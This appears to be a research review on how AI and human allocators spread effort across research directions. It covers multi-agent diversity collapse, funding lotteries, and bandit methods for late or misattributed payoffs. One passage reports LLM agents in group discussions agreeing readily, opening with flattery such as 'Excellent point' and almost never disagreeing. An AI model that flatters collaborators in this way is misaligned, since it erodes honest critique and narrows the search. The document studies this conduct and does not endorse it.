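Discussion could widen a search by exposing agents to unfamiliar ideas, or narrow it by making them agree too soon. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) examined over 10,000 research proposals on 20 machine-learning topics. In each session, a group of agents discussed a topic and wrote one proposal. Each type of group had 50 sessions per topic. The Vendi score estimates how many distinct ideas a collection contains. For 50 proposals, it ranges from 1 if they are all identical to 50 if they have nothing in common.

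Groups of three agents scored 3.09 on average, and groups of seven scored 3.32. Chen, Tong and colleagues divide these scores by group size and emphasize that the result falls from 1.03 to 0.47. But each group wrote one proposal per session whatever its size, so the ratio would have fallen to 0.44 even if the extra agents had made no difference. More than doubling the number of agents barely widened the search, but the data don't show that it narrowed the search.

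Other findings depend on how the study measured variety. With all 20 topics pooled, groups of simulated first-year PhD students scored 8.08 and groups of simulated senior researchers scored 5.57. When variety was measured within each topic, as in a follow-up experiment, the order reversed, with the students scoring 2.24 and the senior researchers 3.13. The within-topic measure is more relevant to an allocator choosing among directions in a single field.

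Chen, Tong and colleagues also recommend having agents write first drafts before they see one another's work, which should protect their independence. But this reduced variety among the senior researchers within all 20 topics, from an average of 3.13 to 2.67, and barely affected variety among the students. Perhaps each agent working alone began with the same default idea, as GPT-4o seems to have done with products.

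The transcripts show agents agreeing readily. In groups with a leader, about 61% of sessions included replies that opened with phrases such as "Building on" or "Excellent point", while fewer than 1% included open disagreement. The ranking of group structures stayed the same when groups mixed models from three companies. A mixed group may therefore still need separate budgets for its members to pursue different directions.

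### Whether variety improves results

The best controlled evidence that variety helps comes from MLE-bench, a set of 75 past machine-learning competitions. Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, first analyzed 11,000 runs using six language models. Agents with more varied early ideas won more medals, but the language models' ability could explain both. The three strongest averaged 3.5 types of machine-learning model in their first five ideas, compared with 2.8 for the other three.

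They then changed the variety directly. On 22 competitions, with ten attempts each, they compared agents that had the usual instructions to vary their ideas with agents told to propose similar ones. With the instruction to propose similar ideas, agents used at most two types of model in their first five ideas in 70% of competitions, up from 40%. The share of attempts that won a medal fell by 6.9 percentage points with one search method and 8.4 with another.

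About half of this drop came from two competitions on converting written text to its spoken form. The agents told to propose similar ideas kept trying a language model called T5 and running out of time. Agents with the usual instructions sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other ideas to fall back on. Variety helped here mainly by keeping agents from repeating a failed implementation, and that benefit should shrink as agents become better programmers. The low-variety agents also had plenty of evidence that T5 was failing, whereas an allocator locked into A has no evidence about B.

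This experiment shows that removing variety does harm, but not that adding more would help. *FML-bench* gives mixed evidence on whether it would. In one comparison of agents using the same language model, those that explored more widely tended to do better, and wider exploration was associated with better performance on five tasks. When the agent stayed the same and the language model changed, variety was not decisive, and skills such as reasoning and coding also mattered.

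### Weaker models and divided budgets

A mix of models may include some that are worse at carrying out projects. If only a weak model picks projects in B, and they succeed half as often as they would with a stronger model, B looks worse than A, just as it did when the evaluator missed half of B's successes. It is safer to have the weak model propose projects in B and the strong model run them.

Dividing the budget also gives each allocator less evidence. If five allocators split 100 projects equally and keep their results private, each learns from only 20. Even if an allocator with the Beta(4,36) prior spent all 20 on B and succeeded at B's true rate, its estimate of B's success rate would rise to only 23%. If the five shared their results, they could reach the 41 trials needed for B to overtake A, but only if something made them run those trials.

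When Chen, Wen and Kirchner removed the forum where their agents shared results, the best score on sycophancy after 150 methods fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. This suggests that sharing helps, but they ran each version only once. Removing internet access while keeping a literature review raised the score by about as much, to 29.4%, so both changes could be noise.

Agents may not need to work in isolation to stay varied. When Wen and colleagues assigned directions to a team of agents, the team's work stayed varied even though its members shared their findings and code. An allocator could use this approach by reserving a separate budget for each direction and letting everyone read the results.

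## What have science funders learned from setting money aside for unlikely ideas?

Science funders have learned that reserving money for risky ideas produces a wider spread of outcomes, and that drawing lots among proposals experts consider sound does not visibly lower the quality of results. They know much less about ideas experts consider unsound, because they usually reject those before drawing lots.

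A funding panel is in much the same position as the allocator in the example of directions A and B. It judges proposals by current knowledge and gets results only from the ones it funds. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) cites evidence that researchers abandon between a third and a half of the projects that funders turn down. A panel that wrongly rejects a direction like B will therefore seldom find out.

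### How reviewers score novel proposals

Boudreau and colleagues ran an experiment inside a grant competition at a US medical school. The competition had asked for ideas on hormone-related diseases and received 150 short proposals. The team recruited 142 of the school's researchers and gave each one 15 randomly chosen proposals to score from 1 to 10 for likely impact, which produced 2,130 scores, about 14 per proposal. Reviewers did not know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them, and applicants did not know who the reviewers were.

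To measure novelty, a librarian tagged each proposal with about a dozen terms from the standard index of medical research. A proposal counted as more novel if more of its pairs of terms had never appeared together in any indexed paper.

The most novel proposal had an expected score 2.67 points lower than the least novel one. That is about one standard deviation of the individual scores, and about two standard deviations of the proposals' average scores. Most of the drop came from the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the least novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score.

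Nobody knows how good the proposals were, so the most novel ones may have deserved their low scores. The estimate also uses only the 689 scores for which the researchers had enough background data on the applicant. Those scores cover roughly 50 proposals, a small sample for judging how a proposal's own features affect its score.

Reviewers disagreed no more about the most novel proposals than about the others. If they had seen these proposals as gambles, some would probably have scored them very high and others very low. Their shared low opinion is closer to the confident Beta(4,36) prior than to the vague Beta(1,4). Adding reviewers would then only make the low average more precise. Boudreau and colleagues point out that neither averaging nor hiding names can correct this kind of bias.

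### Long funding that tolerates failure

The best evidence that tolerating failure improves results comes from *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011). The paper studied the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a US charity that at the time funded biomedical scientists in five-year terms and let them choose and change their own projects. The institute tolerated early failure and gave scientists it dropped two more years of money to wind down. A standard grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, was usually shorter and paid for a project described in advance. Renewal depended much more on whether that project had worked.

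Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists the Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 who had won prestigious early-career awards and were otherwise funded in the usual way. They used award winners because the Institute picks outstanding scientists, so a comparison with typical grant holders would prove little. They gave more weight to award winners whose records made them likely candidates for the Institute, and then compared how each group's output changed over time.

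| Type of paper | Increase associated with Howard Hughes funding |
|---|---|
| All papers | 39% |
| Papers in the top 1% by citations | 96% |
| Flops (cited less than the scientist's least-cited earlier paper, allowing for age) | 35% |

The scientists also moved further from their earlier topics. The number of flops rose roughly in proportion to the total number of papers, so the share of papers that flopped hardly changed, while the share reaching the top 1% rose by about two-fifths.

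Appointment by the Institute also brings prestige and generous funding, and the study cannot separate their effects from that of the longer horizon. The Institute gives excellent scientists more freedom to decide what is worth exploring, but it does not reserve money for any neglected direction.

### Who fills the reserved slots

Other programs directly reserve money for risky ideas, often with a lottery as the last step. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* describes the usual design, in which reviewers remove weak or ineligible applications and the funder then funds randomly drawn applications from the rest until the money runs out.

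| Program | Who decides what can enter | Who fills the slots | More novelty? | Better results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 Ideas (Austria) | Scientific board, then jury | Lottery | Some signs | Wider spread of citations |
| Explorer Grants (New Zealand) | Reviewers | Lottery | Not reported | No clear effect |
| Experiment! (Volkswagen Foundation, Germany) | Staff, then jury | Half jury, half lottery | More varied subjects | About the same |
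| Swiss National Science Foundation | Reviewers and panels | Ranking, with a lottery near the cutoff | Not reported | Not reported |

The Austrian program is the best evaluated of these as a reserve for high-risk research. Vingre, Machado and colleagues (2026) examined its grants in *Evaluation of the Austrian Science Fund (FWF) 1000 Ideas programme*. The grants range from €50,000 to €175,000 for up to two years (Vingre, *Funding high-risk research*). A scientific board checks whether anonymous applications are plausible and sufficiently risky. An international jury then decides which are fundable, and a lottery helps decide which of those get money.

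Compared with the fund's ordinary grants, success depended less on how often others had cited an applicant's earlier work. It depended more on signs of unconventional research, such as publications that combined fields nobody had connected before. A lottery can't prefer such people, so this suggests that fine ranking by experts had been holding them back. (Part of the difference could also come from who applies to each program.)

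Citations to the funded work varied more than citations to work under ordinary grants, as they should in a program for risky ideas, but Vingre does not report a higher average. About a quarter of grant holders said their projects had not met their original aims, which Vingre takes as a sign that the risk was real. That failure rate also suggests that the risk was moderate, since an allocator with either prior in the running example would expect a project in B to fail at least 80% of the time.

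The FWF reports that the evaluation found 1000 Ideas works best as a separate program. With a separate budget, speculative proposals do not have to beat well-prepared ordinary ones.

### What grant lotteries reveal

A lottery lets a funder fairly compare the people it funded with those it turned down, which panels almost never allow. New Zealand's Health Research Council has drawn lots among shortlisted applicants since 2013, so winners and losers should differ only by chance. Researchers followed 88 of these applicants for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published about 5% fewer papers than losers, but the uncertainty ranged from 33% fewer to 39% more, and the citation results were similarly inconclusive. HERC, the Oxford health economics group that took part, calls the study relatively small.

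The trial compared researchers' total output, and those who lost the draw could work on something else or find funding elsewhere. Even a larger trial of this kind would therefore provide little evidence about neglected ideas.

The Volkswagen Foundation compared jury selection with a lottery in its Experiment! program, which ran from 2013 to 2021 and offered up to €120,000 per project. Knoke explains in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* that from 2017 a jury chose the best 15 to 20 proposals in each round. The foundation then put every eligible proposal, including the jury's choices, into a drum and drew the same number at random.

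In both groups, 60% of projects led to publications. DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025), a summary of a talk by the program's director, reports that patents and effects on later funding and careers were also very similar. This suggests that the jury added little by ranking proposals it had already judged sound. However, the program made only 183 grants, so at most 91 can have been drawn by lottery. With groups that small, a real difference of ten percentage points could easily go unnoticed.

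The lottery did change who received money. Women's share of grants rose from one in six to one in four, which Knoke links to the greater success of early-career researchers. Small subject areas also did better. These changes suggest a wider search, but they don't show that the ideas were more novel.

The lottery also excluded most proposals. In the first round, the Volkswagen Foundation received 594 applications, shortlisted 119 and entered 85 in the draw, or 14% of the total. Anything the staff or the jury considered hopeless had no chance, much like a research direction to which Thompson sampling gives a probability of zero.

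The Swiss lottery covers an even narrower range, because its purpose is to break ties. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, set out a method for deciding which proposals enter it:

1. A statistical model combines the reviewers' scores and estimates each proposal's rank, with a range of plausible ranks around it.
2. The budget sets a provisional cutoff.
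3. Proposals of similar quality whose ranges include the cutoff go into the lottery.

Applying the same rule to A and B shows its limits. Suppose the cutoff is A's 30% success rate. Under the Beta(1,4) prior, the 95% range for B runs from about 1% to 60%, so B enters the lottery. Under Beta(4,36), the range is about 3% to 21%, so B is rejected outright. The very novel proposals in the medical school experiment could also be rejected, because reviewers gave them lower scores but disagreed about them no more than usual.

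Lotteries can also change who applies. The British Academy reports that its pool of applicants grew by about 70% after it began drawing lots for small research grants. About 60% of applicants pass its quality threshold. A larger pool might contain more unusual ideas, but these figures don't measure what the applicants proposed. CoARA's *Assessment lotteries*, guidance from a research assessment coalition, describes the effects of such lotteries as largely unknown.

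### Proposals written with language models

Funders can give reserved slots only to ideas that somebody proposes, and language models may be making those ideas more conventional. In *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied grants from the NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US agency that funds basic research in most fields outside medicine. They used about 5,700 confidential proposals from two universities, including rejected ones, and about 131,000 public summaries of funded projects.

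They first estimated how much of each summary a language model had written or revised, by comparing its vocabulary with human text from 2021 and with a model's rewrite of that text. They then measured how far each summary was, on average, from the projects the agency had funded the year before. They compared each researcher's proposals with one another, so differences between adventurous and cautious researchers could not produce the result.

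Proposals with more signs of AI use were more similar to recently funded work. On a 100-point scale of distinctiveness, funded projects with high use (the 75th percentile) were about five points lower than those with low use (the 25th percentile) at the NSF, and about four points lower at the NIH. Wording alone doesn't seem to explain this. When Qian and colleagues had a model rewrite old summaries without changing the science, the summaries' average distinctiveness stayed nearly the same.

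At the NIH, the same increase in AI use was associated with about a four-percentage-point higher chance of funding and about 5% more papers, but no clear increase in highly cited papers. At the NSF, AI use was not associated with either funding or papers. The follow-up lasted only a year or two, which is too short to judge work whose importance takes longer to recognize.

These are correlations, and researchers may use AI more when a project is routine. But if AI use causes the shift, the NIH pattern could reinforce itself. Proposals would become more like past grants and win more often, and later proposals would then resemble those winners. He et al. observed a similar cycle in their research loop, where the model imitated the changes it had already accepted.

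### Questions that cannot yet compete

Some good questions go unfunded because nobody has paid for the groundwork. *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) gives the example of a researcher who wants to know how AI-driven news systems serve a small language. There is no dataset, no agreed measure of success and no partner in the news industry. A rival who studies a widely used English-language system already has data, measures and preliminary results. A panel can reasonably judge the rival's project more feasible every time, so the small language remains poorly studied for lack of earlier research.

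Trattner and LaRosa expect this to get worse as AI makes polished applications easy to write. Panels may then rely more on preliminary data and track records, which partly reflect earlier funding. Trattner and LaRosa cite a 2018 study of Dutch early-career grants by Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, which compared applicants just above and just below the cutoff. Although their review scores were nearly identical, the narrow winners received more than twice as much later funding over the next eight years. The gap arose partly because the narrow losers applied less often, and research done with the first grant did not explain it.

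In November 2026 they proposed offering limited preparation grants and judging them by how much uncertainty they resolve. These grants would fund pilot studies that are useful only for their information, which Thompson sampling never does. Judging grants this way also resembles rewarding a project for changing the allocator's estimate, whatever the result.

The proposal would work best for questions a panel knows it can't answer. One success in B would raise the estimate by 13 percentage points under the Beta(1,4) prior, which makes a pilot look informative, but by only two points under Beta(4,36). A panel confident that B was a dead end would expect to learn almost nothing from a pilot and would have little reason to fund one.

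### Which lessons apply to an AI allocator?

Scientists avoid projects that will probably fail partly to protect their careers, since their next grant may depend on the current one. Howard Hughes funding removes some of that pressure. An AI agent has no career to protect, so promising it that failure is acceptable may change little. The Dublin agent switched to cautious proposals after its bold ones failed, even when its instructions allowed another bold attempt.

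The long interval before judgment does carry over from the Howard Hughes comparison. The Institute's scientists had five years, whereas a new branch in Fork-and-Flush has about 6% of the budget in which to overtake work that the agent has already refined. An allocator can copy the Institute by giving a new direction more time before comparing it with the old one. It should then count the best results as well as the average, because tolerance for failure seems to have mainly improved the best results.

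AI probably shares the reviewers' bias against very novel work. Boudreau and colleagues found no sign that reviewers were protecting their own interests, and think experts misjudge such work because they interpret it through what they already know. A model trained on the published literature could easily make the same mistake, and the evidence on shared errors suggests that a panel of several models would not reliably correct it.

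The lottery results support choosing at random among competent proposals, since the jury's favorites did no better than proposals drawn at random. But an AI allocator would not get the extra applicants that lotteries seem to attract. A proposer model won't generate bolder ideas when the selection rule changes unless someone also changes its instructions or training.

The largest difference is how long it takes to gather evidence. Telling a 50% success rate from a 30% one with reasonable reliability takes about 90 projects in each direction, or 180 in all, which is nearly as many as the Volkswagen program funded in eight rounds. A loop with five-minute experiments, like the one He and colleagues studied, could finish them in 15 hours. An allocator whose projects each take months is in a position much closer to a human funder's, and will have to make most of its choices without such a test.

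If trials take few resources, an allocator could also draw some projects at random from those the experts rejected, which these lotteries avoid. An allocator that controls the whole budget needs this more than a single funder does, because a direction it rejects has no other source of funding, whereas a researcher turned down by one funder can apply to another.

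## Can exploration correct undervaluation when payoffs are late or hard to attribute?

Exploration can correct undervaluation when payoffs are late, as long as the allocator doesn't count unfinished projects as failures. It usually can't when the records credit a neglected direction's payoffs to another direction or omit them, because extra trials then repeat the same error.

The examples so far mostly assumed that each result arrives quickly and clearly belongs to one project. In research, both assumptions often fail. A project that builds a dataset may lead to a discovery only years later, and the log may then record the discovery as a success for the project that used the dataset.

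### Ten trials with eight results missing

Suppose a quota gives direction B ten projects, five of which will eventually succeed, and the allocator starts with the Beta(1,4) prior. At the review, only two of the ten are old enough for a payoff to have arrived, and one succeeded while the other failed. An allocator that counts a missing payoff as a failure sees one success and nine failures, so its estimate for B falls from 20% to 13%, and the quota has worsened the undervaluation it was meant to correct.

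If the allocator counts only the two matured projects, its estimate for B rises to 29%. A greedy allocator would still pick A, at 30%. Under Thompson sampling, B would have a 42% chance of getting the next project, compared with 5% if the allocator had counted the eight missing results as failures.

Now suppose that every result arrives promptly but the log records half of B's successes as A's, so B's apparent success rate is 25%. The table shows the allocator's estimate for B if B's projects succeed at exactly their true rate.

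| Projects tried in B | Every result correct | Last eight results missing, counted as failures | Half of B's successes credited to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 13% | 23% |
| 100 | 49% | 45% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 49% | 25% |

Late payoffs distort the estimate less as matured projects come to outnumber unfinished ones, but misattributed credit keeps the estimate at 25% no matter how many projects the allocator runs.

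Crediting A for B's successes does more harm than missing half of them, because it also raises A's estimate. With a 10% quota, B has to keep at least 64% of the credit for its successes to look as good as A. If the allocator splits its projects evenly, B has to keep 80%, because the credit lost from more B successes is then spread over fewer A projects. A larger quota can therefore make the comparison less fair.

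### What delay adds to regret

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, worked out how much delay costs when the records are accurate. They used the standard optimism bonus but calculated it only from results that had arrived. With two directions whose success rates differ by Δ, the expected regret after T projects is at most

8 ln T / Δ + 3.5Δ + Δ × G,

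where G is the largest number of projects in the worse direction that are awaiting results at any one time, on average. Only the last term comes from delay. For A and B, Δ is 0.2, so 50 unfinished projects in A would add at most 10 lost successes, whether the search lasts for a thousand projects or a million.

This result assumes that the delay doesn't depend on whether a project succeeds, that failures eventually get reported, and that each result comes with a record of which project produced it. It also assumes fixed success rates. If rates can change in any way, which theorists call the adversarial case, delay multiplies the regret guarantee instead of adding to it. For example, a guarantee proportional to √T becomes five times larger when every result arrives 24 projects late.

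Even if late payoffs only add a fixed delay, that delay can use up a whole research agenda. If an allocator starts 40 projects a year and payoffs take three years, it will have started 120 projects before it sees its first result. With a 10% quota and the Beta(1,4) prior, B would normally overtake A after about 30 projects, or nine months. The delay extends this to 150 projects, or nearly four years. With the confident Beta(4,36) prior, the delay extends the wait from 410 projects to 530, or from about ten years to thirteen, so most of that wait comes from the prior.

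An optimism bonus can also shrink while the allocator is learning nothing. If the allocator divides the bonus by the number of projects started, each new project reduces it, even if no result has come in. Joulani and colleagues avoid this by dividing by the number of results.

In the earlier case, A has 90 projects with 27 successes and B has 10 projects, but now only one success is visible in B. If the allocator counts every project and treats missing results as failures, B scores 1.06 and A scores 0.62. B gets the next 18 projects, and if none of their payoffs has arrived by then, its score drops below A's. The allocator has then counted the mere start of those projects as further evidence that B is poor.

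### Correcting for results that have not arrived

In some settings nothing marks a failure when it happens, so it looks the same as a success that has not happened yet. *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (Vernade, Cappé and Perchet, 2017) studies this problem in online advertising, where a person may buy a product long after seeing an advertisement. It cites data from the advertising company Criteo in which 35% of purchases came within an hour, while about 13% came from advertisements shown more than two weeks earlier.

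Their correction is

estimate = successes seen so far / (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ),

where τᵢ is the probability that a success on project i would have shown up by now, given the project's age. Suppose the ten projects in B all started together, and at their current age one in five eventual successes has appeared. The denominator is 10 × 0.2 = 2, so one visible success gives an estimate of 50%, which is B's true rate.

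The estimate is right on average but very noisy. There is a 35% chance that no success is visible yet, which would make the estimate zero. The margin of error that Vernade and colleagues use is five times as wide as it would be for ten completed projects. If the allocator combines the correction with its Beta(1,4) prior, its estimate for B is 28%, still slightly below A's. The correction stops unfinished projects from counting against B, but the allocator still needs some reason to keep exploring while it waits for results.

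Another approach is to ignore every project younger than some cutoff. Vernade and colleagues show that this works as well as any method in the long run, but the allocator learns nothing until the first projects reach the cutoff. In their simulations, which ran for 10,000 rounds with a cutoff of 1,000, this approach lost far more at the start than the corrected estimate did.

If the allocator stops tracking a project, it misses any later payoffs. If only a fifth of successes arrive while it is tracking, A and B appear to succeed 6% and 10% of the time. A reliable method then needs about eight times as many trials of the worse direction to tell them apart as it would if it saw every success.

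The correction also requires the allocator to know how quickly successes appear. Vernade and colleagues assume that this timing is the same for every option and suggest learning it from past data. A neglected direction has little such data, so an allocator would probably borrow the timing from A. If half of A's successes have appeared by that age, the correction estimates B's success rate at 1 / (10 × 0.5) = 20%, which wrongly confirms the allocator's original opinion.

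### When successes take longer than failures

There is good evidence that unusual research takes longer to be recognized. In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) examined research articles published in 2001 across all disciplines. They counted a paper as novel if its references combined journals that no earlier paper had combined, and they gave more weight to unlikely combinations. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to end up in the top 1% by citations, but less likely to be among the most cited in their first few years.

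Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science*, looked for papers that went largely unnoticed for years before becoming popular. Their measure compares a paper's yearly citations with a straight line from its first year to its peak, so papers that stay far below the line for a long time score highest. Across 22 million papers, they found a continuous range of delays, not just a few exceptions. Many of the delayed papers eventually became important outside the discipline in which they appeared, which also makes it easy to credit their payoff to the wrong research direction.

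These studies suggest that novel directions have longer delays than familiar ones, so an allocator that expects the same timing from both is likely to be wrong. But citations measure attention, which can lag behind a discovery for social reasons, and the studies don't show that most ignored papers are valuable.

Failures can appear much sooner than successes, since an experiment may crash on its first day but a useful idea may take years to prove its worth. Suppose B's five failures appear immediately and its five successes come later. An allocator that counts only the results it has received lowers its estimate to 10%, which is even worse than the 13% from counting all missing results as failures. It should choose which projects to include based on their age, leaving out early failures until the successes from the same period have had time to arrive.

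In *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions*, Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues (2021) simulated an extreme case of late payoffs, with three options over 60,000 rounds. The best option's successes and the other options' failures both arrived 5,000 rounds late. A standard method that eliminates weak options permanently dropped the best one. A method using the usual optimism bonus favored the worse options at first and never made up the loss.

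Their remedy gives each direction two estimates, one that treats missing results as successes and one that treats them as failures. For B, with one success, one failure and eight results missing, the estimates are 90% and 10%. The allocator drops a direction only if its higher estimate, plus a margin for chance, is below another direction's lower estimate, minus a similar margin. It therefore won't drop B as long as most of B's results are missing.

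This protection weakens as the slowest projects take longer. For a gap of 0.2, the limit that Lancewicki and colleagues prove on losses grows with the time it takes 95% of results to arrive. They also prove that some loss is unavoidable. If 60% of results arrive only by the time 50 more projects have been chosen, any method loses at least five successes on some problems with this gap.

### Payoffs that never reach the record

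Han (2026), in *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays*, extends this approach to cases where no results from the best direction ever arrive. The method again treats missing results as successes. If A's failures all arrive by some deadline, A's estimated success rate falls toward its true rate, while B's stays high because its results are missing. The allocator can therefore settle on B without any observed success from it.

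That is useful when B's payoffs are real but invisible. But the same rule treats a direction whose researchers never report failures as if it always succeeded, so a line of work could stay funded because it never produces a conclusive result.

Han also proves that no method can correct for some kinds of missing payoffs. Suppose that in both A and B, the allocator sees 30% of projects succeed and 50% fail, and never learns the outcome of the other 20%. In one possible world, B's untraced projects all succeeded and A's all failed, so B's true success rate is 50% and A's is 30%. In the other, the rates are reversed. The allocator sees the same data in both worlds, so whatever it does, it loses at least 10 successes per 100 projects in one of them, and its regret there grows in proportion to T.

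No quota or bonus can overcome this result, because more trials only produce more identical data. Correcting the undervaluation requires tracing at least some of the missing payoffs.

### Payoffs without a label

Sometimes an allocator can see that its agenda has produced a success but not which project was responsible. In *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback*, Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) studied a version of this problem in which the allocator sees only the total payoff arriving in each round, which may combine the delayed results of several earlier choices.

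Their solution is to stay with one option for a long time. If a run in B lasts much longer than the typical delay, most payoffs that arrive during it come from B. The method compares the options after each set of runs, drops those that look clearly worse, and makes the next runs longer.

A quota's effect depends heavily on the arrangement. In the table below, B always gets a tenth of all projects. Each payoff arrives after a fixed delay, and the allocator credits it to whichever direction it is working on then.

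| How the quota arranges B's projects | Apparent rates with a delay of 5 projects | Apparent rates with a delay of 15 projects |
|---|---|---|
| Every tenth project | B 30%, A 32% | B 30%, A 32% |
| 10 in a row out of every 100 | B 40%, A 31% | B 30%, A 32% |
| 50 in a row out of every 500 | B 48%, A 30% | B 44%, A 31% |

Suppose an AI divides projects between two agendas, A and B, and credits each payoff to whichever agenda is running when it arrives. If a quota gives B every tenth project and payoffs arrive five projects late, A gets the credit for B's payoffs and B gets credit only for A's. Giving B ten projects in a row helps, because some of B's payoffs then arrive while B is still running, but it would not help if the delay were fifteen projects. Guaranteeing an agenda a minimum run therefore helps only if the run is longer than the delay, as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's five-year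 terms might be.

With suitable runs, Pike-Burke and colleagues prove that the missing labels cost surprisingly little. For K options with bounded delays, their worst-case regret is of the order of

√(K × T × ln K) + K × (average delay),

which is about what an allocator could achieve with every payoff correctly labeled. But the allocator must know the average delay, or at least an upper limit on it, and the analysis assumes that all options have the same pattern of delays. If B is slower than A, many of B's payoffs may still arrive during A's runs.

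The searches can also be very long. In one simulation, the options succeeded 50% and 60% of the time, and delays averaged 50 rounds but varied widely. One version of the method took about 250,000 rounds to eliminate the worse option.

Pike-Burke and colleagues point out that without further information, nobody could solve this problem by studying old records. The allocator can separate the payoffs only because it controls when each option runs. Analyzing the logs better may therefore not remove the need to schedule the quota's projects differently.

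### Judging projects by early signs

An allocator can avoid some of the wait by using surrogates, which are early measurements that predict a later outcome. Doctors might use a fall in cholesterol as a surrogate for a lower risk of heart disease. Athey and colleagues proposed combining many such measurements into a surrogate index,

index = E[Y | S, X],

which is the expected long-term outcome Y given the early measurements S and what was known before the project began, X. The allocator would fit the index to old projects whose outcomes it knows, then use it to score new ones.

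*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind the method. In terms of research directions, they are:

1. Nothing unrecorded affects both which direction a project belongs to and how well it turns out.
2. Once the allocator knows a project's early measurements and background, knowing its direction adds nothing to the forecast (surrogacy).
3. Early measurements predict the final outcome in the same way for new projects as for old ones (comparability).

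These assumptions can be reasonable when the early measurements capture how an action works. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) applied the surrogate index to price discounts for subscribers. It assumed that a discount affects long-term revenue and retention only through things the company can observe sooner, such as how much content subscribers consume.

A neglected direction is a much harder case. Suppose half of A's projects show promising early results. Those projects eventually succeed 50% of the time and the others 10%, for an overall rate of 30%. B's true success rate is 50%, but only a fifth of its projects look promising early on because B pays off in a different way. An index fitted to A's history would predict a success rate of 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18% for B, and more trials would make the allocator surer of that estimate.

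*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) warns that assuming surrogacy where it does not hold can introduce this kind of bias. The error can also favor a bad option. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how unmeasured factors that influence both early and late outcomes can make long-term benefits look too large. In the extreme case, called the surrogate paradox, a change increases short-term engagement with a product but reduces long-term retention. A research direction could similarly produce impressive demonstrations but few lasting results.

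A safer method uses early signs to update a forecast, but also tracks the forecast's uncertainty and waits for the real outcome. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) presents one developed for podcast recommendations at Spotify, where the aim was to find shows that people would keep returning to for 60 days after discovering them. The method updates the forecast for a show each day as listening data come in, and uses Thompson sampling to choose what to recommend.

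In simulations with real data on 200 shows, this method did almost as well as a hypothetical one that saw all 60 days at once. Using only whether people returned on the second day did much worse, and was the only approach that showed no sign of ever settling on the best shows. Waiting for complete results was about as bad until day 60, when they began to arrive. In another simulation, where a new show replaced an old one every day, waiting for complete results never caught up.

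The method was then tested for two months with hundreds of millions of Spotify users. For recently released shows, it increased long-term listening per recommendation by over 50% compared with a system that waited for complete results. This is strong evidence that early signs can speed up learning, but it isn't evidence about exploration, because the tested version did no deliberate exploring.

The method's success also depended on its prior, which Zhang and colleagues fitted to complete listening histories from 200 earlier shows. With an uninformative prior, the method did no better than waiting. An allocator rarely has 200 completed projects in a direction it has neglected, so it would have to fit the prior to projects in other directions. It could then misjudge B from its early results for years, until the real outcomes corrected the forecast.

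Some early information is useful even without such a history. Wen and colleagues give the example of an idea that scores badly because its training run became unstable. A search that uses only the final score might abandon the whole direction, but an agent that reads the training log can find the fault, change a setting and test the idea again. This helps most when the log shows a clear technical failure, and less when an idea works as intended but its value depends on later research.

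### Re-scoring projects and randomizing funding

The simplest remedy for late payoffs is to keep checking old projects after their funding ends. In the example of ten trials, the allocator's estimate for B had dropped to 13% at the review. Suppose the allocator starts no more projects in B but lets the eight unfinished ones run. Four of them succeed, and when the allocator corrects the record, its estimate for B rises to 40% and overtakes A's without any new trials.

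This can free an allocator from lock-in with very little loss, but only if the allocator finishes the projects and someone revisits the results. A keep-or-revert loop does neither, because it evaluates each change once and moves on. Re-scoring can't make up for too few trials, and ten are too few to overturn the strong Beta(4,36) prior.

Some ideas need new experiments as well as a review of the old results. Wen and colleagues found that directions involving reinforcement learning and in-context learning (learning from examples in the prompt) mostly failed on the small models they used, but they think these directions might work on more capable ones. If so, the early results were accurate but predicted the directions' later value poorly. Automated researchers record their failed experiments by default, so an allocator could keep a list of directions to try again when models improve.

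Re-scoring does not help if the log credits a success to the wrong direction. An allocator can instead measure B's contribution by assigning funding at random, without tracing individual successes. Suppose it randomly divides independent research teams into two groups. Each team in the first group runs ten projects in A, and each team in the second runs five in A and five in B. The teams working only on A will average three successes and the mixed teams four, even if the mixed teams' logs credit every success to A.

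The drawback is that the test must be large. Detecting that difference with reasonable reliability takes about 35 teams in each group, or 700 projects in all, while comparing A and B directly would take about 180 projects if the labels were correct. The teams also have to keep their work separate during the test. If the mixed teams share a useful tool from B with the others, the difference between the groups shrinks, and halving that difference would quadruple the number of teams required.

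### Research without a gradable outcome

Many problems in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, have late or untraceable payoffs. Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision for its automated researchers because it has a single objective measure of success, and acknowledges that most alignment problems are not nearly as neat. Wen and colleagues call problems with such a measure "outcome-gradable." Each of their training runs took less than two hours, and a remote server then scored the agent's predictions. The agents' high scores therefore show what automated research can do when feedback is fast and can clearly be traced to one method.

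Suppose A is a gradable problem of this kind, while B is the question of whether a safety method will still work in models far more capable than today's. We may not be able to answer B until such models exist. If they behave well, it may still be unclear whether the method was responsible. A quota can fund work on B, but that work may never produce the evidence an allocator would need to choose B without the quota.

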